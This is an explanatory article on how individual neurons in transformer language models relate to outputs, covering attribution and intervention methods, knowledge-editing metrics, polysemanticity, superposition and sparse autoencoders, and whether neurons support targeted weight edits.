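# Links between individual neurons and the output of transformer language models, and whether they support targeted editing

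## What is a neuron, and what counts as a targeted edit?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Much of the arithmetic in a model happens in small repeated units called neurons, and even a modest model has several hundred thousand of them. A good deal of research starts from the claim that specific neurons are tied to specific outputs, such as the word "again" or the name of a capital city. The practical hope is that engineers could find the neurons that produce a wrong or unwanted output and change only those.

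*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses "locate-then-edit" for methods that find the parameters corresponding to a piece of knowledge and then overwrite them. Its examples include a method that alters "knowledge neurons", which supposedly express one fact each, and ROME, which rewrites a whole weight matrix.

Targeted editing requires more than a link between a neuron and an output. Suppose a neuron raises the probability of "Ankara" after "The capital of Turkey is". Changing that neuron is a precise edit only if it does little else and no other neurons supply the same answer once it stops. Measuring the link on one prompt doesn't establish either condition.

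### Inside one MLP layer

A transformer is a stack of blocks. At each token position, the model keeps a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. Each block adds to this sum twice, once from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and once from an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. After the last block, an "unembedding" matrix converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

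A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write out what a single neuron does in most current models. With $x$ for the residual stream at one position (after a rescaling step), the neuron computes an activation $a$ and adds a vector to the stream:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{vector added} = a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

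The neuron has two input vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, and one output vector, $w_{\text{out}}$. Swish is the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$. It nearly equals $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and nearly equals zero when $z$ is large and negative. In between, it falls to a minimum of about −0.28.

Each dot product measures how strongly the residual stream points along one of the input vectors. Suppose the dot product with the gate vector is 2, which Swish turns into 1.76, and the other dot product is 1.7. The activation is then 1.76 × 1.7, or about 3, so the neuron adds about three times its output vector to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions from all its neurons, each with its own vectors.

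If the second product has the opposite sign, the activation becomes −3, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress this property in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* because older designs mostly lacked it. A neuron in an older model had a single input vector. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it could only add its output vector or add nothing.

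*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced the gated design, SwiGLU, and found that it predicted text better than the older layers with the same amount of compute, but offered no explanation for the improvement. SwiGLU uses three weight matrices per layer, where the older design used two. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), it is now standard in open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Much of the early work on neurons used models without gates, so its results may not hold for gated models.

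Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, with 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That makes 458,752 neurons in total. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 entries, or 12,288 weights, and all the neurons together hold about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion weights.

The word "neuron" is ambiguous, and the meaning a study chooses can change its results. Some earlier studies used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output, after the neurons' output vectors had been summed, instead of the neurons' activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two choices on the task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects in Llama-3.1-8B. The set of units that accounted for the model's behavior was about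 a hundred times smaller when they used activations. They suspect this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which makes a neuron a more natural unit than a single number in the summed output.

### Patterns in, tokens out

The idea of interpreting neurons individually owes a lot to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that each neuron in an MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works like an entry in a lookup table. The neuron's input vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and its output vector is a value that raises the scores of tokens likely to follow that pattern. Unlike an ordinary lookup, which returns one entry, an MLP layer returns the sum of all its values, each weighted by how well its key matched.

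Geva and colleagues tested the keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 160 neurons at random and collected the 25 sentence openings that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these openings and found at least one for every neuron, such as openings that end in a time range or openings about television shows. The patterns mostly concerned the last word in the lower layers and shifted to the topic in the upper layers.

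The test of the values was stricter. For each neuron, the researchers checked whether the token that the output vector raised most was the next token in the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link between a neuron's pattern and its top token is real but weak, even allowing for a test that considers only one token and one example per neuron.

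Two other results in that paper don't fit well with the idea of one neuron per output. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from every neuron's top token. When a neuron's top token did match its layer's, it was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of".

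A polysemantic neuron fires on several seemingly unrelated inputs, so an edit to its output vector would affect how the model handles all of them. Researchers dispute how common such neurons are. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) revive the argument that most neurons have only a few describable roles. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If it holds for a given fact, no single neuron represents that fact, and the neurons that represent parts of it also represent parts of other things.

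Even so, the lookup-table interpretation is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes an MLP layer as the same sum over neurons and compares those neurons with the features that a sparse autoencoder, a second network, learns to extract from a model.

In a follow-up paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split a neuron's influence on a token into two factors: the neuron's activation, which varies with the input, and the dot product of its output vector with the token's row of the unembedding matrix, which is fixed. Ranking the vocabulary by this dot product shows which tokens the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. When an output vector is interpretable, it tends to favor related words. One in GPT-2, an OpenAI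 model from 2019, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top. Annotators could fit about 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

### How far one neuron can move a token

Take the neuron from the earlier example, with its activation of 3, and suppose that the fixed factor for "coffee" is 0.5. The neuron adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the logit of "coffee". Softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the logit, so an extra 1.5 multiplies the token's odds by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. If "coffee" stood at 20%, its odds go from 0.25 to 1.12:

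$$\frac{0.25 \times e^{1.5}}{1 + 0.25 \times e^{1.5}} \approx 0.53$$

Adding 1.5 to the logit for "coffee" raises its probability from 20% to about 53%, provided the other logits stay fixed. The same increase raises a token from 1% to only about 4%. With an activation of −3, "coffee" falls from 20% to about 5%.

The other logits change too, because the output vector has a dot product with every token in the vocabulary. Llama 3 has 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions to distinguish them, so practically no output vector could change one token's logit without changing any others. The calculation also covers only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. Unless the neuron is in the last layer, later layers process the changed residual stream and may strengthen or cancel that effect.

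### Weights, activations and text

Discussions of neurons often conflate a neuron's weights, its activation and its effect on what the model writes. The weights are the 12,288 numbers in the three vectors, and they are the same for every input once training ends. The activation is a single number that the model computes at each token position, so a prompt of a thousand tokens yields a thousand activations for the same neuron. A change in activation can shift the probabilities of tokens without changing the text. If the software always picks the most probable token, raising a token's probability from 1% to 4% will usually leave the text unchanged, while raising it from 20% to 53% means that token is picked.

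A neuron's weights can be misleading by themselves, as one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open research model, shows. Its output vector lies close to the direction for "again", so its weights make it look like an "again" neuron. Its two input vectors are similar, which suggests that their products with the neuron's input should usually share a sign and the activation should usually be positive. But when Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on about 20 million tokens with GLUScope, the gate product was positive and the other product negative in 67.7% of cases, so the neuron was subtracting "again". The strongest of these cases came mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". Both products were negative in 17% of all cases, and these included the ones where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once".

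Experiments on neurons also come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. The first changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. In 2022, Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons in GPT-2 whose top tokens were harmless and friendly, and held their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. GPT-2 returns to its original behavior when the intervention stops. The second kind rewrites the weights, so the change affects every later input. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that offers both. Users can set a neuron's activation to zero or to the largest value in its layer, or choose from a separate menu of methods that alter the weights.

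Some temporary changes to a neuron's activation can be reproduced exactly by a lasting change to its weights. Holding the activation at zero on every input has the same effect as setting the 4,096 entries of the neuron's output vector to zero. Holding the activation at 3 cannot be reproduced within the neuron, because rescaling the output vector only multiplies whatever activation the input produces. A successful experiment with activations therefore does not necessarily show how to make a lasting edit.

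Someone editing a single neuron's weights can change its input vectors, which alters when the neuron fires, or its output vector, which alters what it adds whenever it fires, on any text. If the neuron responds to 3.6 patterns, an edit meant for one of them also affects the others.

### What an edit has to achieve

A targeted edit is a lasting change to a few weights, meant to alter one output or behavior and leave the rest alone. Yao and colleagues put the goal formally. Let $f$ be the original model, $f_e$ the edited one, and $y_e$ the new answer. The prompts that ought to change make up the edit's scope, $I$, and unrelated prompts make up $O$:

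$$f_e(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \in I \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \in O \end{cases}$$

Most of this research edits facts, because a program can check the answers. The new "fact" is often false, so that it can't be mistaken for something the model had already learned. Suppose an edit is meant to make the model name Istanbul as the capital of Turkey. Four tests can be used to evaluate that edit.

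| Test | Example prompt | Wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The capital of Turkey is | Istanbul |
| Generality | Turkey's seat of government is in the city of | Istanbul |
| Locality | The capital of Greece is | The same answer as before |
| Portability | The strait that runs through Turkey's capital is the | Bosphorus |

Reliability is the share of edits that produce the new answer on the edited prompt, and generality is the same share on rephrasings of that prompt. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model and the original agree. It is easy to score well on any one of these measures alone. Yao and colleagues tried ordinary further training, restricted to selected layers, on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On a standard set of factual edits, reliability was 99.9% and generality 97.5%, but locality was 1.0%, meaning that the model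 changed its answer on nearly every unrelated prompt. Knowledge Editor, a method in which a second network predicts the weight change, reached 94.4% locality but only 13.4% reliability, since edits that barely change the model also leave most unrelated answers unchanged.

Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated outputs unchanged, whether or not they were correct. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on edits that spare unrelated answers, counts how many of the edited model's token predictions match those of the model before the edit, so an old mistake about Greece should survive an edit about Turkey. The score is always an estimate from a sample, since nobody can test every unrelated prompt. The term also varies between papers. Benz and colleagues call this property "specificity" and use "locality" for edits confined to a small set of parameters, which describes the method rather than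 its side effects.

Yao and colleagues later added portability because the rephrasings in existing tests often differed from the original prompt by only a few words. They replaced the subject with another name for it ("Türkiye"), asked the question in reverse (which country has Istanbul as its capital?), and asked questions that need one further step of reasoning, like the one about the strait. A model that names Istanbul but still places the capital far from the Bosphorus has learned little more than a new phrase. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives the example of an edit that changes the US president, after which the model should also name the current president's party correctly. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that the scores in Yao and colleagues' results were about 50% for portability and 90% for generality.

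Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, also require that a model keep its general abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions, as edits accumulate. They object to the usual scoring method, "teacher forcing", in which the evaluator gives the model the correct answer up to each token before it predicts the next one. A model that has been given "Buenos" can easily predict "Aires". When they applied a long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an existing method, AlphaEdit, reliability was 91% under teacher forcing and 60% when the model had to write the answer by itself.

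## How is the link between a neuron and an output measured?

Researchers measure the link between a neuron and an output through correlation, attribution or intervention. Correlation shows that a neuron tends to be active when an output appears. Attribution estimates, usually from gradients, how much the neuron contributed to one particular output. In an intervention, researchers change the neuron and measure how the output changes. Only intervention lets them observe an effect directly, but it takes a separate run of the model for each of several hundred thousand neurons. Many studies therefore use correlation or attribution to select neurons, then intervene on those.

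### Correlation

The simplest way to guess what a neuron responds to is to read the passages that activate it most, as Geva and colleagues' students did for 160 neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) automated this for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $21,000, using a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. A gated neuron's activation can be negative, so they kept separate lists of the passages with the most positive and most negative activations. One neuron was strongly negative on passages about Portland and Puget Sound, in the Pacific Northwest, and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast".

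A language model read 10 to 20 of the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a description, repeating this until there were 25 candidates. A second model, called a simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activation at every token in new passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones. For one neuron in the last layer, a description listing word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86, while a vaguer one about technical terms and official documents scored 0.01.

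On 100 random neurons, the best automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average. Descriptions by a human expert, who could test them on the simulator, averaged 0.55. However, Choi and colleagues had trained that simulator on automatic descriptions. When they used an ordinary language model instead, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. They had adapted a 2023 method from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, whose descriptions of GPT-2 neurons averaged 0.151. The two projects used different models and texts, so the difference in scores isn't a clean measure of progress.

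These scores measure how well a description predicts when a neuron fires, mostly on the texts where it fires most strongly. Choi and colleagues found that neurons with high attribution for an output sometimes had activations much weaker than on those texts, and the description may not apply at these weaker levels. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

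A probe works in the other direction: it starts from a behavior and looks for neurons that predict it. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on the model's activations $a_i$:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i a_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of the behavior, such as giving a false answer. A sparse probe adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, to the prediction error that training minimizes. The penalty pulls every weight toward zero with the same force $\lambda$, however small the weight is. A neuron that doesn't reduce the error enough to overcome this force gets a weight of exactly zero, so only a few neurons have nonzero weights.

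An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the behavior, but not that the model uses that information. A neuron that fires on text about France would help a probe predict the answer "Paris" even if the neuron had no effect on the logit for "Paris". If two neurons carry the same signal, the penalty may keep one and drop the other, so a neuron missing from the list may still be relevant.

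Strong activation is also a poor guide to influence. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied facts in BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. For each fact, they picked about four neurons, by either activation or attribution, and set them to zero. The probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 1.47% of its original value with the neurons picked by activation, and by 29.03% with those picked by attribution.

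### Attribution

The gradient of an output with respect to a neuron's activation is the slope of the output at the current activation. A single backward pass through the model computes this slope for every neuron at once. Multiplying it by the activation gives an estimate of how much the output would fall if the activation dropped to zero:

$$\text{activation} \times \text{gradient} = a\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

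Activation times gradient gives the exact effect of setting a neuron to zero only if the slope stays the same down to zero. Suppose the probability of the right answer is $F(a) = \sigma(4a - 2)$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation, and $a = 3$. The probability is then $\sigma(10)$, or 0.99995, and the slope is only 0.00018. Activation times gradient is 3 × 0.00018, or about 0.0005, so the neuron looks irrelevant. But setting it to zero would cut the probability to $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12.

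Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with such flat regions. They wanted to credit a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, but researchers have since applied the method to neurons. Instead of using the slope at one point, it averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline, here zero, to the actual value:

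$$\mathrm{IG} = a \int_0^1 F'(\alpha a)\, d\alpha = F(a) - F(0)$$

In the example, this gives 0.99995 − 0.119, or about 0.88. The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it holds whenever only one neuron's activation changes while the earlier layers and the rest of its own layer stay fixed. Integrated gradients are therefore a slow way to compute the effect of zeroing a single neuron. They are also slightly inexact in practice, because software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With the 20 steps that Dai and colleagues used, the example gives 0.85.

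Dai and colleagues' formula scores a neuron by changing that neuron alone, so the score amounts to the drop in the answer's probability when the neuron is set to zero. If their software followed the formula, they selected the neurons with the largest drops, and zeroing those neurons afterwards mostly repeated the measurement used to select them.

Judging by their running times, the original software and its open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, almost certainly scale all the neurons in a layer together rather than one at a time. BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so scaling each neuron separately through 20 steps on nine prompts would take 6.6 million gradient computations per fact. The original search took 13.3 seconds per fact on average, which would mean half a million computations per second, far too many for the V100 chips it ran on. Scaling a whole layer together takes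 only 12 × 20 × 9, or 2,160, computations per fact. The replication has a similar running time, about a day for 27,738 facts, or roughly three seconds each.

When many neurons move together, the equality holds only for the sum of their scores, which equals the total change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. An individual score can differ a lot from the effect of zeroing that neuron. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3 and the answer's probability is $\sigma(4(a_1 + a_2) - 2)$. Zeroing either one changes almost nothing, because the other keeps the probability near 1. Moving them together gives each a score of 0.44, half of the drop from zeroing both.

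The opposite error is also possible, because a score computed over a whole layer can miss a neuron that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two values, here 1 and 3. As both rise from zero in proportion, the first is always smaller, so it gets all the credit and the second gets none. Yet setting either to zero reduces the output to zero. However, such a score can also find backup neurons that one-at-a-time tests miss.

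Arora and colleagues point out that researchers use the name "integrated gradients" for several different computations on neurons. Some vary the neuron's activation directly, while others vary the model's input and track how the activation changes. The method remains popular. *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses it to look in both attention and MLP layers for neurons tied to a model's ability to tell true statements from false ones.

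Another way around the flat region is to measure the logit instead of the probability. In the example, the logit is $4a - 2$, a straight line, so activation times gradient gives exactly 12, the full drop from 10 to −2. But a real neuron's effect on the logits also passes through later layers, which bend the curve again. RelP, short for "relevance patching", reduces this problem by simplifying the backward pass. It builds on attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a neuron had the activation $a'$ from a second prompt in place of its own activation $a$. RelP replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$:

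$$\text{attribution patching: } (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} \qquad\qquad \text{RelP: } (a' - a)\,\rho$$

To compute $\rho$, RelP treats some quantities that depend on the input as constants: the attention weights, the divisor in each rescaling step, and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in Swish. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. The neuron from the previous section, with dot products of 2 and 1.7, shows why the halving is needed. Once Swish's factor is fixed at 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 1.7, or about 3. Doubling the neuron's input would double both dot products and quadruple the activation, so multiplying the input by the gradient counts the activation twice and gives 6. Halving the gradient brings the result back to 3, so the scores still add up to the right total.

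Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates from RelP and attribution patching with the results of real patching on 100 pairs of prompts. In each prompt, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. The second prompt of each pair swaps the names. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. That test scored the summed outputs of whole layers, and Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to individual neurons. RelP needed one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

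RelP inherits a theoretical weakness from layer-wise relevance propagation, the older method its rules come from. Sundararajan and colleagues had criticized that method because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. A high RelP score is therefore a good reason to test a neuron, but not a substitute for testing it. Arora and colleagues ran their final evaluations on the original model, without RelP's simplifications.

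### Intervention

An intervention runs the model twice on the same prompt, once normally and once with a change to the neuron, and compares the outputs. If $F(x)$ is the output on prompt $x$, the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with $v$ is

$$\text{effect} = F(x \mid a \leftarrow v) - F(x)$$

The choice of $v$ determines what the result means.

| Intervention | What changes |
|---|---|
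| Zero ablation | The activation becomes 0 |
| Mean ablation | The activation becomes its average over a dataset |
| Resampling ablation | The activation becomes its value on another input, picked at random |
| Patching | The activation becomes its value on another input, picked for comparison |
| Scaling | The activation becomes a multiple of its own value, such as double |
| Weight change | The neuron's input or output vectors change, for every input |

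Zeroing a neuron can mislead because the neuron may never be zero in normal use. Suppose the neuron in the example stays between 2 and 3 on all text, with an average of 2.5. Its value carries almost no information about any particular prompt, but later layers depend on its steady contribution. Zero ablation cuts the answer's probability from nearly 1 to 0.12, while mean ablation leaves it at $\sigma(8)$, or 0.9997. The large drop under zero ablation comes from putting the model in a state that never occurred in training. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about altering pixels to test image classifiers, since the score might fall only because the altered image looks unnatural.

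Mean ablation can also set a neuron to a value it never takes. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, its mean is 3. Resampling avoids this because the replacement comes from a real input, though the neuron may never take that value alongside the current activations of its neighbors.

Patching gives more control over the comparison than zero ablation does. Suppose someone copies a neuron's activation from "The capital of Greece is" into a run on "The capital of Turkey is". If the neuron promotes city names in general, its activation would be about the same on both prompts, so patching it would change little, even if zeroing it made "Ankara" much less likely. Patching would have a larger effect if the neuron distinguishes Turkey from Greece. Such a neuron is a better candidate for an edit that should change the answer about Turkey and no other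 country, and zero ablation alone might not distinguish it from the general one.

Scaling a neuron's activation shows how much the neuron can affect the output, which may be more than it does in ordinary use. When Dai and colleagues doubled the activations of neurons found by attribution, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 31.17% of its original value. Doubling the activations of neurons picked by activation reduced it by 1.27%. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga intervened on neurons more broadly and found a linear relationship between their activations and the model's outputs. Where that holds, the effect of a small change predicts the effect of a larger one, unlike in the sigmoid example.

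Testing a lasting edit requires changing the model's weights. The *knowledge neurons* software can set the output vectors of selected neurons to zero or replace them with the embedding of another word (the vector that represents it in the model). Its documentation shows an example that overwrites the neurons for the capital of France with "london". Testing only the France prompt would miss most of the possible side effects.

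Any of these results needs a control, and randomly chosen neurons are a weak one because most neurons have little effect on any given output. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons to account for nearly all of its behavior on a verb-agreement task, and a random set of five neurons has about a 0.2% chance of including any of them. A larger effect than that of a random set shows that the selected neurons influence the output, but not that they are specific to it. A stricter control would use neurons that the same method finds for a different fact, or neurons in the same layer with similar activations and equally long output vectors.

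Testing the selected neurons on unrelated facts also helps, provided the facts really are unrelated. In the replication, suppressing a fact's neurons affected other facts slightly more than in Dai and colleagues' original results. The replication's developer suspected that some of these "other" facts were the same fact under a different label.

### From probabilities to text

A drop in probability as large as the 29% average that Dai and colleagues found may not change the model's text. An answer that starts at 90% and loses 29% of that falls to 64% and is still the most probable token. Any answer that starts above about 71% also remains the most probable, because it stays above 50%. A much smaller drop could change the text if the answer starts at 41% and the next most probable token is at 40%.

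Some studies measure the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. Arora and colleagues did this with the singular and plural forms of a verb. The difference changes sign exactly when the other answer becomes the more likely of the two, although a third token could still be more likely than both. Researchers have to generate text with the model to find out whether an intervention changes what it writes.

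### Do descriptions predict effects?

A description that predicts when a neuron fires could still be wrong about how the neuron affects the output. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had generated for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little or none of the effect that the descriptions implied.

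Newer results are more encouraging, at least for neurons already selected by attribution. Arora and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. Using Choi and colleagues' descriptions, they sorted 23 of these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", then scaled each group's activations. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, changed the answer to the capital of a different state. The researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and picked a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, so the success rate for an arbitrary description is probably lower.

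## Does a neuron do one job or many?

A lasting change to a neuron takes effect whenever that neuron is active, so the more unrelated jobs the neuron does, the more of them an edit can disturb.

The problem gets worse when one neuron drives another. The introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons* points out that if two neurons each serve five unrelated purposes, a single weight between them governs 25 connections between purposes, so adjusting one connection disturbs the other 24. In a transformer, neurons connect through the residual stream, and the dot product of one neuron's output vector with a later neuron's input vector acts as that weight.

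For several years, much of the field believed that neurons typically have many unrelated jobs, and most researchers turned to other units of analysis. In late 2026, researchers at the startup Goodfire and in a fellowship program at Anthropic argued that this was a mistake.

### The case for many jobs

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, read the sentences that activated a neuron most, as Geva and colleagues' students had done, but did so for several collections of text. The same neuron's top sentences seemed to share a simple theme within one collection but a different theme in another. They attribute this partly to each collection covering only a small part of the range of sentences people can write. An engineer who had studied a neuron only on encyclopedia articles might therefore edit it for one purpose and unintentionally change how the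 model handles fiction.

Other neurons seemed to respond to a mix of patterns even within one collection. One in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (2026) reported that many neurons in language models fire on several distinct patterns. Its method, which separates these patterns before describing them, predicted activations in three open models better than methods that write one description in a single pass.

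Superposition offered an explanation for all this. In a simple version from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which form about 103 million pairs, so a code like this could represent far more concepts than there are neurons. It would also be very hard to edit, because weakening neuron 1 to change what the model does with cats would affect chairs too.

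Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn such codes in training. They gave a network an input $x$ made of several features, forced it through a smaller number of hidden units $h$, and trained it to reproduce the input:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

A network with two hidden units and five features represents only two of the features when they are usually present, but all five when they are rare. Each feature then has its own direction in the plane of the two hidden units, and the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbors.

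Rarity matters because two hidden units can reproduce five features when only one feature is present at a time. Suppose each direction has a length of about 1.2 and every entry of $b$ is −0.45. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, its output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its two neighbors each get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two features get negative numbers, which ReLU replaces with zero.

When features 1 and 3 are both present, they point 144° apart and mostly cancel, so both of their outputs are zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45, so the only feature in the output is one that was absent from the input. If each feature appears in 1% of inputs, a feature that is present appears alongside another only about 4% of the time, and the errors are worth accepting for three extra features. If each appears in half of all inputs, this happens 94% of the time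 and the code is useless.

The pentagon would work just as well at any angle, so which features share a hidden unit is arbitrary. That was discouraging for anyone who wanted to interpret neurons one by one. But the toy network's hidden units, unlike a transformer's neurons, have no nonlinear function, and the demonstration can't show how much superposition a real model has.

A neuron can also have several jobs without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen, and the simplest is a rotation. A network with two features and two neurons has enough neurons to give each feature its own, but if the feature directions are diagonal to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. So evidence against superposition isn't necessarily evidence that each neuron has one job.

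### The turn to sparse autoencoders

If concepts are spread over neurons, researchers have to recover the concepts before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder does this with a second network, trained on a layer's activations $a$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2$ plus the penalty $\lambda \sum_i |f_i|$, the same kind of penalty that limits how many neurons a sparse probe uses. The features $f_i$ usually far outnumber the neurons, and only a few features are active at a time. From about 2023, researchers increasingly described these features instead of neurons.

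The features come from an approximation of the model, which was poor in 2024. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that when a leading autoencoder's reconstruction replaced a model's activations at one layer, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Features are also awkward to edit. A feature isn't a weight of the model, so a lasting change based on one requires changing the weights of all the neurons that carry it, and those neurons also carry other features. If neurons were interpretable by themselves, an editor could skip this step. Arora and colleagues gave some hope of this by finding that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

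### Rereading the classic examples

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for tangled neurons. He had helped produce some of that evidence and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The essay is labeled a "working hypothesis".

The most famous neuron that seems to do more than one job is in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that the network had put two unrelated things in one neuron to save space. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. If so, the neuron has one job, but deleting it to stop the network recognizing cats would still damage its recognition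 of cars.

A second example from the same network did more to establish superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in an unusual combination of dog neurons for later layers to read. In the toy model, the output step does this. Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination, so the network wasn't storing anything there. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of this type.

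Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. Under superposition, neurons in the smallest networks should instead be the most likely to mix unrelated concepts, because those networks have the least space.

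This is good evidence about one family of image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, an earlier paper on the image classifier AlexNet, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most, explained the network more completely and more understandably than neurons did. The two results may be compatible, since AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1 and Cammarata blames old architectures for much of the mess.

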